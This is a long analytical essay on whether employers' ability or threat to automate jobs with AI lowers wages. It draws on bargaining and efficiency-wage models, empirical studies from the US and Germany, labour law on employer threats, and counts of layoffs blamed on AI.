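The value of the vacancy depends in turn on the chance of automating it. Let k be the cost of advertising the job, f the chance of filling it this quarter, and J the value of a filled job. Then

V = −k + fJ + (1 − f) × [the discounted value of pA − C + (1 − p)V next quarter],

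where C is the expected cost of automating. Suppose that an empty job would be worth 20 without any chance of automation, and that the firm has a one-in-ten chance of turning it into an automated position worth 50 at a cost of 10. That chance adds a tenth of 20, so the empty job is worth about 22.

The worker and firm then split the surplus by Nash's formula. The firm's gain from hiring is J − V, the value of a filled job minus the value of a vacancy. A higher V reduces that gain, so the firm is less eager to hire and the wage is lower. In the model, firms automate only vacant jobs and never replace an employee with a machine, so the threat to an employed worker is that the employer could manage without a successor. Leduc and Liu estimated that firms automate about 9.6 per cent of unfilled vacancies each quarter, so firms do act on the threat in the wider economy. It goes unused only in negotiations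 that end in a hire.

The threat also grows in a boom, because automation becomes more profitable just when plentiful jobs would normally let workers push up their pay. Marx's Wiltshire farmers, who brought in machinery after wages rose, behaved in much the same way. The stronger threat makes wages rise less than they otherwise would, so hiring stays cheap and employment swings more over the business cycle.

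Leduc and Liu fitted the model to American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. They found that without the automation threat, labour-market tightness (vacancies per unemployed person) would be 31 per cent less volatile, and its volatility relative to that of real wages would be 36 per cent lower. Wage growth would also follow productivity growth more closely.

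The figure of 36 per cent measures how much the threat's rise and fall adds to the business cycle, not how much the threat lowers wages. In the version "without" the threat, Leduc and Liu kept the probability of automation at its normal level instead of setting it to zero, so their estimate cannot be used to work out how much more workers would earn if no employer could automate anything.

A fall in workers' bargaining power can account for much, but not all, of the effect attributed to automation in the model. When Leduc and Liu kept the probability of automation fixed but reduced workers' bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.3, labour market tightness fluctuated almost as much as in the full model, but its fluctuations relative to wages were still about a fifth too small.

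The option to automate also helps workers. It makes vacancies more valuable to firms, so they create more of them and unemployed people find work sooner. Critics who cite only the threat to wages leave out this effect. In the estimated model, an improvement in automation technology reduces unemployment and raises wages, but wages rise by less than productivity, so labour's share of income falls. The worker in the earlier example would lose pay because her employer has a better alternative, but recover some of it because she has better alternatives too.

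Leduc and Liu treat the value of an empty job as the employer's fallback in Nash's formula. Their result depends on this choice, which Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky questioned. If an employer could get the value of an empty job only by walking away, that value would lower wages only where it exceeded the profit from filling the job. Their choice is defensible if talks sometimes collapse for outside reasons. In Byambasuren's model of Germany, unions for different groups of workers bargain separately over wages, and the firm then decides how many people to employ. There, too, the threat works by improving the employer's outside option.

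### Fear of the sack and effort

Bargaining theory leaves out a point Marx and Kalecki thought essential, that employers want effort as well as low wages. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, modelled employers who cannot watch their staff all the time. Workers do not fear dismissal when an equivalent job is easy to find, so firms pay more than they otherwise would to make the job worth keeping. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment gives workers a reason to fear dismissal.

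A worker who slacks saves effort worth e but risks dismissal at a rate q, the rate at which the employer detects slackers. She will therefore work only if q times her cost of job loss is at least e, which means that the job must be worth at least e/q more to her than unemployment. The employer has to pay enough to create that advantage, and the advantage is worth less if she would soon leave the job anyway or could soon find another. Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition for the lowest wage at which people work is

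w = benefit + e + (e/q)(b/u + r),

where the benefit is what she would receive while unemployed, b is the rate at which people lose jobs for reasons unrelated to their conduct, u is the unemployment rate and r is the interest rate. The term b/u is there because, in a steady labour market, as many people find jobs each month as lose them. When unemployment is low, each unemployed person therefore finds one quickly.

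Suppose that effort costs a worker the equivalent of $1,000 a month, unemployment benefit is $2,000 a month, and the employer detects slackers at a rate of 0.5 a month. Two per cent of workers lose their jobs each month for other reasons, the interest rate is 1 per cent a month and unemployment is 5 per cent. To prevent slacking, the employer has to pay the benefit, plus the cost of effort, plus a premium of ($1,000 / 0.5) × (0.02 / 0.05 + 0.01), or $820. The wage is therefore $3,820 a month. If unemployment doubles to 10 per cent, it falls to $3,420. In the model nobody slacks at these wages, so the stronger threat of dismissal makes labour $400 a month cheaper without employers ever sacking anyone for slacking.

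The promise of a machine could have the same effect without any rise in unemployment, if workers believe other jobs will be harder to find. The outside-option objection does not apply here because the employer sets the lowest wage that keeps people working rather than bargaining, and that wage depends directly on how much workers would lose if they lost the job. Closer monitoring can also lower the wage. In the example, detecting slackers twice as often would reduce it to $3,410, almost exactly the effect of doubling unemployment, so it is hard to separate the fear of replacement from surveillance by looking at pay or effort alone. Higher unemployment benefits raise the required wage dollar for dollar.

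The same calculation applies to workers deciding whether to complain. A complaint is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds the chance of dismissal multiplied by the cost of dismissal. The news about software raised Maria's cost of job loss from $10,080 to $14,700. If complaining about the rota carried a one-in-ten risk of dismissal, the complaint would have had to be worth more than $1,008 to her before the news and more than $1,470 after it. The news would therefore deter her from making complaints that carried the same risk and were worth between those two amounts.

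### Jobs that are doomed anyway

Fear of automation can also weaken discipline. Shapiro and Stiglitz noted that the wage needed to prevent shirking rises with the rate at which people leave for reasons other than being fired for it, because a worker who will have to go anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". Suppose that each employee of one firm comes to expect a 12 per cent chance a month of losing the job to a machine or for other reasons, however well they work, while the chance elsewhere is still 2 per cent. The wage needed to keep them working rises from $3,820 to $4,020.

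An announcement about AI may both make other jobs scarcer and shorten this one. With unemployment at 10 per cent and a 12 per cent monthly risk of job loss in this firm, the necessary wage is $3,620, and discipline is still stronger than before the announcement. The two effects cancel at a monthly risk of about 22 per cent, when employees expect their jobs to last another four or five months on average.

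The effect therefore depends on what managers tell people. Everyone has a reason to work harder if a manager announces that software will replace half the team and the best performers will stay, but not if the whole department will close in the spring. A general forecast that AGI will do most jobs in five years lies between the two. In the example, a dismissed worker would find another job in under three months, so whether her old job will still exist in five years makes little difference to what she would lose by being sacked today.

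Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, found a further reason why the risk of replacement can raise pay. In their model, workers work on a project in sequence, and each can see whether the previous person did the work. The manager sees only whether the project succeeded and pays bonuses based on that. In an all-human team, people work partly because if one slacks, the next will too, and the project will probably fail. An AI agent does its task regardless of what happened before it, so a worker who thinks AI may be doing the later tasks has more reason to slack.

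With three workers, the manager's best plan is to replace the first or the last with AI some of the time, at random, and never the middle one. The first and middle workers then earn more than before, and the last earns the same. The manager may leave some AI capacity idle, so unused AI can also raise pay. The result depends on workers watching one another, which a firm would need less if its software already recorded everyone's output.

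New recruits may also demand higher pay. Byambasuren cites work by Cavounidis and colleagues on American drivers of horse-drawn wagons (teamsters) in the years when motor lorries were arriving. Younger workers avoided an occupation they expected to disappear, and those who entered it earned more as compensation. Similarly, if medical students had believed Hinton's forecast and chosen other specialties, hospitals that still needed radiologists would have had to pay more for them.

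### Cheaper workers make the machine less attractive

When a threat to automate lowers wages, it also reduces the firm's gain from automating, so the firm is less likely to buy the machine. In the first example, the machine would have earned the firm 30 a day on output of 100, so running it would have cost 70. The wage before the threat was also 70, so the firm would have saved nothing by switching. After the wage fell to 55, the firm would have lost 15 a day by switching.

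*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines how far this effect can restrain automation across many firms. In the model, each firm saves the difference between the wage and the cost of AI on every task it automates. Displaced workers spend less, which hurts all the firms that sell to them, but the firm that dismissed them bears only a fraction of that loss. Firms therefore automate more than is good even for their own profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then let wages fall as displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs.

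Their formulas show how strongly a lower wage restrains automation. Suppose that a task costs 100 in wages or 30 with AI, that ten firms compete, and that each displaced worker's lost spending equals 35 per cent of the wage, as the paper's illustrative values imply. Each firm saves 70 by automating a task and bears a tenth of the lost spending, 3.5, so its net incentive to automate is 66.5. If the wage falls to 60, the incentive falls to 27.9. When some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms automate in proportion to this incentive, so they automate less than half as much. They stop only when the wage falls to about 31, just above the cost of using AI.

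Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution" because the people who keep their jobs earn little more than it would cost to replace them with machines. Unlike in the bargaining examples, wages fall here because firms have already displaced workers, not because workers fear displacement. If fear alone lowered wages, the saving from automation would shrink before anyone lost a job.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) reaches a related result in a model where each firm may automate because it expects the others to. If the others automated, their lay-offs would shrink the market, and a firm that kept its staff would have to cover its payroll by selling into that smaller market. The more wages fall in response to lay-offs, the smaller that payroll is, and the more workers the other firms must displace for automation across all firms to sustain itself.

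## What wage data show about automation threats

Theory leaves open whether the threat of automation can lower wages if employers never buy the machines. Wage records are of limited help because they don't show why people earned what they did.

Low pay growth in automatable jobs is weak evidence that the threat of automation holds down wages, because several other causes of low pay growth are also most likely to occur in those jobs. Suppose that over ten years pay in call centres rises 5 per cent less than pay in other offices. Managers may have mentioned chatbots in every pay round. But software may also have taken over the simple calls, so firms needed fewer people. Customers may have stopped phoning, firms may have moved the work abroad, or the union may have lost most of its members. Experienced staff may have left, which lowers average pay even if nobody's own pay falls.

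Byambasuren gives two reasons why comparing firms that have robots with firms that don't would not isolate the threat either. Dutch research found that automation took about five years to displace workers, so people whose employer has just bought a robot may still feel threatened. Those who survive the first lay-offs may also expect more. Fear can spread between firms too, since workers in a plant without robots may know what happened at a nearby plant that installed them. Researchers have therefore measured the threat across a whole industry, occupation or district. Such measures capture what people there might expect, but they don't separate it from the effects of automation that has already happened.

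### Computers in American industries

Leduc and Liu tested the idea behind their model on quarterly wages in 12 American industries from 1985 to 2019. Their measure of the automation threat combined the falling price of computers with a McKinsey Global Institute estimate of how much of each industry's work machines could do. That estimate was about 0.3 for education and above 0.6 for manufacturing, transport and catering. If cheaper computers increase employers' bargaining power, wages should fall most in the industries with high estimates.

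Wages did fall, but only slightly. The estimate implies that when computer prices halve, wages in an industry scoring 0.7 fall by about 0.06 per cent within the quarter, relative to wages in an industry scoring 0.3. Because wages adjust slowly in these estimates, the gap would keep widening, perhaps to 2 or 3 per cent, but would take about eight years to get halfway there. Leduc and Liu call the reduction significant, though it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

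The decline of unions over the same years might explain the result. When Leduc and Liu controlled for each industry's union membership, the estimated effect on wages tripled but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. That estimate also covered only 2000 to 2019, and losing fifteen years of data may have reduced its precision as much as controlling for unions did.

Their results for hiring are much firmer. A 1 per cent rise in the measured threat increased vacancies by about 0.35 per cent, and unemployment fell, as their model predicts when the option to automate makes vacant jobs more valuable. The evidence is therefore weakest on wages, which matter most to the critics of AGI. American firms also bought many of these cheaper computers, so the estimates combine the effects of the threat with those of automation itself.

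Arnoud compared occupations instead of industries, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, and an existing index of how easily machines could do each job. The threat of automation lowered wages and reduced the extra pay that people earned for experience in their occupation. The abstract gives no figure for either loss, and the paper is an unpublished manuscript. The index also doesn't record which employers had bought the machines. Arnoud had earlier planned a test on British data that match employees to their employers. Such data could help by allowing a comparison of people who do the same job for different firms.

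### Robots in German districts

Byambasuren began by measuring how much less German manufacturers pay workers than those workers add to revenue, a gap known as the wage markdown. The calculation divides the percentage rise in output when a plant uses 1 per cent more labour by labour's share of the plant's revenue, then removes the part of the gap that arises because the plant charges customers more than its costs. In the average plant between 1997 and 2018, an additional worker brought in €1.27 for every euro of pay, and so received about 79 cents of each euro brought in. In the median plant, the worker received 89 cents.

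The 21-cent markdown reflects everything that lets employers pay workers less than they bring in, including a shortage of other employers nearby and workers' reluctance to move, so it can't be attributed to the robot threat alone. A study that used the same method found that American manufacturing workers received only 65 cents. The German markdown also shrank after 1997, and fastest after 2009, while robots were spreading.

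To estimate the effect of robots, Byambasuren allotted the robots in Germany's car industry to districts in proportion to each district's share of the industry's workers. German firms might buy robots in response to German wages, so Byambasuren used the part of the increase in robots that could be predicted from purchases in six other European countries. Only about 7 per cent of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, so even in a heavily exposed district most plants probably had none. Exposure can therefore serve as a measure of the threat of automation.

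Across Germany as a whole, exposure to robots had no detectable effect on the markdown or on wages. Byambasuren then split workers into twelve groups by region (East or West), district union coverage (high or low) and type of job (routine, non-routine manual or cognitive). Among routine workers in eastern districts with low union coverage, one more car-industry robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by 0.05. For a routine worker at the national average, this would mean receiving about 75 cents of the marginal euro instead of 77. Where union coverage was higher, the estimate was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

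Even if robots affected nobody, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of the twelve groups showed a significant effect at the usual 5 per cent level, assuming the tests were independent. Eastern Germany was still a sensible place to look for an effect. It has fewer and smaller employers, and its workers are reluctant to move west. Most of the big car makers are in the west, so eastern workers may have faced the prospect of robots more than robots themselves.

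The size of the effect also depends on the method, doubling to 0.109 if eastern and western plants are assumed to turn labour into output in the same way. When Byambasuren added robots from other industries, the estimate barely changed but failed the stricter of the study's two significance tests. Wages did not fall measurably in these districts. A markdown can rise because workers produce more and their pay doesn't keep up, so they may have missed a pay rise rather than taken a cut.

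### Do unions make the threat worse?

Arnoud found a larger effect on wages where unions were stronger, whereas Byambasuren found an effect only where unions were weak. The wage formula from the previous section can fit both results. A union that raises workers' share of the surplus also raises the amount they can lose. When the machine's value to the firm, m, is 30, workers can lose 22.5 a day with a three-quarters share and 7.5 with a quarter share.

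A union that can delay or prevent the use of the machine also lowers m, the machine's value to the firm. If m falls from 30 to 5, workers with a three-quarters share lose only 3.75, half as much as the workers with little bargaining power.

German institutions seem better suited to lowering m. Works councils, which employees elect, have a say in day-to-day management. Unions mostly negotiate pay for a whole industry in a region, so a threat at one factory has little influence on the wage. American unions usually bargain with individual employers, who can threaten to automate during negotiations. Neither study tested this explanation, and one measured wages while the other measured the markdown. American unions may also have weakened fastest in automatable occupations. In that case, wages in those occupations would have fallen most in heavily unionised places even if no employer had threatened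 anyone.

All three studies concern computers and industrial robots, and their data predate generative AI. Those machines mostly threatened routine factory and clerical work. The prospect of AGI also threatens people who write, program or give advice for a living, so these wage data may be a poor guide to how they will fare.

### Pay since ChatGPT

Researchers can compare wages before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most rank occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI could perform or assist.

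Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, a working paper for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, measured exposure from the questions people put to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Using 2024 wages, they found that more exposed workers earned slightly more, after allowing for education, age, industry and other differences. Exposure to tasks that people handed over to Claude entirely was associated with lower wages, while exposure to tasks on which people worked with it was associated with higher wages. These two associations nearly cancelled out.

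The paper's units are hard to interpret. It reports that a 1 per cent increase in exposure predicts 0.5 per cent higher hourly pay, which, taken literally, would be a large effect, not the minor one described. The signs of the estimates are more reliable than their sizes. More importantly, wages from a single year cannot show whether AI changed anybody's pay. People in well-paid jobs may use Claude more, and the paper found that college-educated workers were the most exposed.

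Edlich and Slok compared wages before and after ChatGPT in 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They reported that real wages grew 6.7 per cent less after 2022 in the occupations that used Claude most, with no detectable job losses. The shortfall in wage growth was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not significant in the highest-paid quarter. Slok (2026) concluded that companies seemed to be capturing the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Axios told readers in *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) that they would keep their jobs but earn less.

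Both economists work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that calls itself a key financing partner for innovative sectors. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in people believing that AI raises profits, although nothing suggests that this interest shaped the results. Three weeks before the study came out, Apollo (2026) published a note in which Slok wrote that there was no consensus on what AI exposure meant.

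The study's own checks cast doubt on its 6.7 per cent figure. Edlich and Slok counted an occupation as highly exposed if people used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance, and only 11 occupations qualified. With a threshold of 0.4, the loss shrank to 1.9 per cent. At 0.6, it was 1.7 per cent and no longer statistically significant. They wrote that the main result lies between these two estimates, but it is more than three times as large as either.

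The breakdown by type of job suggests a possible reason. Edlich and Slok give an estimate for blue-collar workers, although none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. They may therefore have used the exposure score itself in some calculations, instead of dividing occupations into high and low exposure. If they did so in their main calculation, 6.7 per cent is the predicted gap between a job that makes no use of AI and one that uses it for everything. The gap between their two groups would then be about 3 per cent.

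### Pay for new hires

Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so weaker bargaining power should show up first in offers to new hires. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, studied American service industries that depend on knowledge, such as finance, information and professional services. They used job advertisements and online CVs to compare occupations more and less exposed to generative AI within the same firm and year, and adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home.

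By 2026, pay for new positions had fallen by 10.8 per cent in highly exposed occupations relative to barely exposed ones (the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure). The researchers estimated part of that pay data, but advertised wages, which they observed directly, fell by 8.7 per cent. Pay fell most for junior positions, and the largest estimated fall was among junior staff over 40, so the effect is not confined to recent graduates.

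By 2025, relative wages had fallen by a smaller 4.9 per cent in official statistics, which cover all employees, and employment had not changed significantly. The wage estimate depends heavily on how Azar and colleagues weighted the occupations to make them comparable. Without the weighting, the average wage loss since ChatGPT's release drops from about 4.6 to about 1.3 per cent.

Exposed workers also changed employers less often. Direct moves to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of the earlier rate, while the number of people who left and did not soon find work hardly changed. Lower pay also became less likely to make workers leave. Using a standard formula, Azar and colleagues estimated that if employers took full advantage of this, the worker's share of the marginal dollar in the most exposed fifth of jobs would fall from about 91 cents to about 85.

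This resembles Maria's situation after she read the news about software, when she still had her job but had worse prospects elsewhere. But it does not show that fear was the cause. Weaker demand may explain the result if employers advertised fewer good jobs, or workers may have become nervous about leaving a safe post, in which case the promise of AI did discipline them. Azar and colleagues say their estimates cannot distinguish lower demand from choosier employers or from difficulty in moving to less exposed work. Workers became less responsive to pay even in the least exposed jobs, so part of the change probably came from a generally cooler labour market.

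One of their comparisons comes closer to measuring the effect of a threat that employers don't carry out. It separates groups of workers in which somebody had listed an AI skill on a professional profile from those in which nobody had. Their estimates imply that pay for new positions fell by about 7 per cent where people listed AI skills and by a little under 3 per cent where nobody did. If a lack of listed skills means that the employer wasn't using AI, wages fell without automation. The measure is crude, though, because a firm can run a chatbot on its website without any of its staff mentioning AI online.

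In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. This was mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms adjusted the number of jobs rather than basic pay.

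If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about pay, the data show little sign of workers accepting less under threat. The young people who were not hired had no wage to negotiate. These findings may differ from those of Azar and colleagues partly because basic pay covers everyone on the payroll and changes slowly, whereas advertised pay changes immediately. This can't fully explain the difference, because the official statistics also cover existing staff and still showed a fall. The ADP sample includes far more industries and overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, and those differences may matter as much.

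Neither study found mass displacement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier work, including some by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, that found no widespread job losses in exposed occupations. They also warn that the gap they found shrinks when they allow for education, and that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT.

### Policy, unions and technology

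American wages were weak long before chatbots became a concern, and Bivens and Zipperer blame policies that weakened workers, not technology. Policy affects wages through the minimum wage, the rules for forming a union and the amount of unemployment that governments tolerate. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers reached a similar conclusion in 2020. According to Leduc and Liu's summary, they found that technology and globalisation reduced workers' power, but that the decline of unions and the growing power of shareholders mattered more. Shareholders can lower wages without automation by pressing managers to pay out more of the firm's income as profit.

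This explanation is the better supported one for the decades before generative AI. Cheaper computers had a small and uncertain effect on wages in the industries Leduc and Liu studied, and robots had no measurable effect on employers' power across Germany. Because the threat of automation works mainly where unions are already weak, it can't explain why they became weak.

The two explanations are compatible, however, because each can work through the other. *Unions and robots* points out that machines make strikes cheaper for employers, so technology may have caused some of the decline of unions. The loss to routine workers in eastern Germany seems to have required both robots and low union coverage.

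This also makes it hard to tell how much of a wage loss comes from weaker bargaining power and how much from automation. In the wage formula, a worker with a three-quarters share of the surplus and no machine to compete with earns 85 a day. Suppose a change in the law cuts the share to one quarter, and a machine worth 30 to the firm then appears. The law lowers the wage by 30 and the machine lowers it by another 7.5, to 47.5. If the machine had appeared first, it would have lowered the wage by 22.5 and the law by only 15. The final wage is the same in both cases, so an economist who knew only the starting and final wages could defend either division.

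Pay for new staff in exposed jobs began to slip in 2023 relative to pay for other jobs in the same firm. The decline of unions does not readily explain this timing, because it had been under way for decades. A slump in demand for office workers after the pandemic hiring boom could explain it, and so could AI, whether firms were using it or only expected to.

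## When employers' forecasts about AI act as threats

Wage data can't show whether fear lowered pay for new staff in jobs exposed to AI, so this section examines what employers have told people. Premise 2 of the discipline argument is that employers and AI companies convey to workers that a machine can replace them or soon will. This is true in one sense, because chief executives have said so publicly, but critics who call such statements threats are making a stronger claim.

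### What turns a forecast into a threat

Suppose Maria asks for a rise and her manager replies that software will answer half of the calls by next year. His reply is a forecast. If he says he will buy the software unless she drops her request, he is making a threat, because he controls the purchase and has made it depend on what she does. Dario Amodei's warnings about white-collar jobs are forecasts in this sense, at least for people outside Anthropic, because he can't dismiss them.

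Some of what managers say falls between a forecast and a threat. "At these wages, software starts to look attractive" contains no demand and may be true, but a worker would be unwise to ignore it. American courts have long had to classify such remarks, because the law forbids employers to threaten workers who are forming a union but allows employers to argue against the union.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969). Sinclair, one of the companies involved, had told its workers that its finances were precarious and that their "strike-happy" union would probably have to strike to win its demands. It added that a strike would probably shut the plant and that the workers would have great difficulty finding other jobs. Sinclair claimed that the constitutional right to free speech protected these statements.

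The judges disagreed, holding that an employer may predict what a union will do to the company, but must base the prediction on "objective fact" and limit it to "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". An employer may also announce a decision already made to close the plant if the union wins. But it is making a threat if it implies that it might act on its own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity and known only to itself. Sinclair failed this test because the union had not yet made any demands, and because the company admitted it had no grounds for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

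The judges agreed with the lower court that even an employer's honest belief that a union will cause the plant to close is not a statement of fact unless the employer can prove it. They also considered how the workers understood the employer's words, reasoning that people who depend on an employer for their living will pick up hints that "a more disinterested ear" would dismiss.

In bargaining theory, a threat works only if the employer would want to carry it out. The judges applied a different test, and were mainly concerned with employers who threaten to put people out of work "regardless of the economic realities". An employer who truthfully told union supporters that a machine would cost less than the wages they wanted would have a better legal defence than one who was bluffing, and might do more to lower their pay.

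The rule also protects only workers who are organising, so a manager who mentions software when Maria asks for a rise on her own generally doesn't break it. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that conducts union elections, makes the first judgment in each case. Under its chairman Lauren McFerran, the NLRB committed to assessing employers' predictions "in a careful and case-specific manner", so the outcome depends heavily on the wording and the occasion.

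### Amazon, Block and Procter & Gamble

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, sent his staff a memo about generative AI. CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce* quotes him as writing that Amazon would need fewer people for some existing jobs. He expected it to need more people for other kinds of work, but he still expected the total corporate workforce to shrink. The memo did not mention a union, so the Gissel rule would not forbid it, but the judges' questions are still a good way to tell how close it came to a threat.

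Jassy was forecasting something he controlled, since Amazon's management decides how many people the company employs. He also linked the forecast to employees' behaviour, writing that people who embraced the change and became conversant in AI would be "well-positioned to have high impact". An employee could reasonably conclude that people who did not embrace it would be badly positioned. This resembles the manager who promises to keep the best performers when software replaces half the team. However, in this passage Jassy was asking employees to use AI, not to accept lower pay. When Amazon laid off 14,000 people four months later, the remaining staff had reason to take the memo seriously, whatever the cause of the lay-offs.

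The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that with the tools Block was building, "a significantly smaller team" could do more and better work, according to a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times (2026). Dorsey was explaining the cuts, but the workers who stayed could also take his statement as a forecast about their own jobs, because an employer who believes that smaller teams do better may well cut again. He did not strictly threaten them, because he didn't ask them for anything in that statement.

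In November 2026 the household goods maker Procter & Gamble announced a more definite plan, to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, says that it will do so through automation. This is close to the settled decisions that the judges allowed employers to announce. It may also frighten people more than a vague forecast would, because employees can work out that at least one job in five will go but not whose. The same plan would become a threat if managers told a plant that the cut would be 30 per cent with a union and 20 per cent without one, though nothing suggests that they have done so.

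### Threats to close the plant

The best evidence on how such statements affect workers comes from American union elections, in which employers have often warned that they would close the plant or move it abroad. For *Raw Power*, Kate Bronfenbrenner (2000) surveyed the lead union organisers in 407 elections held in 1998 and 1999. Employers had threatened to close all or part of the workplace in 51 per cent of them. Unions won 38 per cent of the elections with such threats and 51 per cent of those without. When the employer threatened to move to another country, unions won 24 per cent.

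Most of the threats were indirect. Forty per cent of the employers made veiled spoken threats, 26 per cent made explicit spoken ones, and only 5 per cent put an explicit threat in writing. At a Mitsubishi plant in Tennessee, a supervisor asked one worker, "Is your family ready to move to Mexico?" Excel Mining Systems in Illinois circulated more than thirty newspaper cuttings about the closure of plants represented by the same union. Journalists had written the articles for the general public, and management turned them into a warning by giving them to its workers. A manager could do the same with an article about AI and jobs.

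Few employers carried out the threat, at least at first. By the time Bronfenbrenner wrote, ten of the 407 had closed all or part of the workplace, five after the union won and five after it lost. She attributed the low figure mainly to the short time that had passed. In her earlier sample, from 1993 to 1995, 15 per cent of workplaces had closed within three years.

The 13-percentage-point difference in union victories overstates the effect of the threats. Employers made them most often in industries that can easily move, such as car parts and textiles, where unions won fewer elections even when employers did not threaten closure. In those industries, unions won 32 per cent of elections with threats and 37 per cent without. In less mobile industries, such as health care and hotels, the figures were 46 and 58 per cent.

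The gap was therefore smallest where workers had most reason to believe the threat. Bronfenbrenner argues that people in a textile mill do not need to hear it, because they have already seen other mills leave. This fits premise 1 very well, since it would mean that an option can weaken workers even when the employer neither uses nor mentions it. But manufacturing unions may also have lost for other reasons, and a theory that explains both large and small gaps is hard to test with these figures.

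A larger study gave similar results. Bronfenbrenner's *No Holds Barred* (2009) surveyed organisers from a random sample of 1,004 union elections held between 1999 and 2003 in workplaces with at least 50 eligible voters, and received answers for 562 of them. Employers had threatened closure in 57 per cent of these, up from 29 per cent in her survey of 1986 and 1987. Unions won 45 per cent of the elections with threats and 53 per cent of the others.

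Both studies rely on union organisers' accounts, and organisers may prefer to blame a defeat on the employer. Bronfenbrenner replied that the NLRB's records, campaign leaflets and press reports repeatedly confirmed what organisers told her, and that employers were unlikely to admit to breaking the law in a survey. The win rates are also simple comparisons, and employers who threatened closure tended to use other aggressive tactics, such as sacking union supporters, which may account for some of the defeats. But she suspected that by the later period employers saved their harshest tactics for elections that the union looked likely to win, which would make the threats seem less effective than they were.

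Older figures, cited in a U.S. Supreme Court footnote, suggest that fear of closure lasts longer than other fears. When misconduct spoiled a union election, the NLRB could order a second one. In the early 1960s, unions won 75 per cent of these repeat elections after employers had threatened to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union, but only 29 per cent after threats to close or move the plant. There were only 267 repeat elections in all, so these percentages rest on small numbers.

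Closure threats were less effective in hospitals and hotels, which cannot move to Mexico, and AI may let some employers with fixed premises make a believable threat for the first time. But an AI threat is less definite. A plant closure ends everyone's job on a known date, whereas software may take over part of each person's work, or none of it. Bronfenbrenner's studies show that a threat can change workers' votes even though most employers have not carried it out. However, the studies measure support for a union, which is a form of voice, and do not measure how much pay workers gave up.

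### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Workers may pay more attention to lay-offs than to forecasts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 1,170,821 job cuts announced by American employers in the first eleven months of 2025 (*Challenger Report*, 2025). Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 of these, or 4.7 per cent, although Lichtenberg's Fortune article *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026) gives the share as 4.5 per cent.

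Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the same months of 2026, or 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN. Part of the rise in AI's share came from a fall in other cuts. Total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*), and government cuts fell by 92 per cent. If employers had announced as many other cuts as in 2025, AI would have accounted for about 11 per cent. The number of cuts blamed on AI still rose to 2.6 times its earlier level.

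These figures count announced job cuts, which may take years to happen or never happen. In November 2026 employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than sixteen times as many as in October. That increase is too sudden to reflect a proportional improvement in AI, and much of it probably came from Procter & Gamble, whose plan runs until 2030. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had more than any other state.

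The count is therefore weak evidence of how many people AI has replaced, but good evidence for premise 2, because it records how often employers publicly give AI as the reason for needing fewer people. Employers also now give this reason in more industries than before. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that the companies citing AI in November were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies".

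Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that some companies were presenting ordinary lay-offs as good news by blaming AI, because investors would rather hear about AI than about weak sales or past over-hiring. In 2025, employers had blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000 job cuts, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI. The firm also reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and in general it wasn't. This test would detect mass replacement across the economy, but not a few thousand lost jobs at one company. The analysis also predates most of the cuts that employers have blamed on AI, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

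Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that people should read the announcements closely. The headline attributes the lay-offs to AI, he said, but the company writes that it *expects* AI to cover the work. A company that dismisses people because it hopes software will replace them has let them go because of AI, even if the software later fails, so this isn't quite AI washing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose business depends on employers believing in AI, has said that some companies blame AI for lay-offs they would have made anyway.

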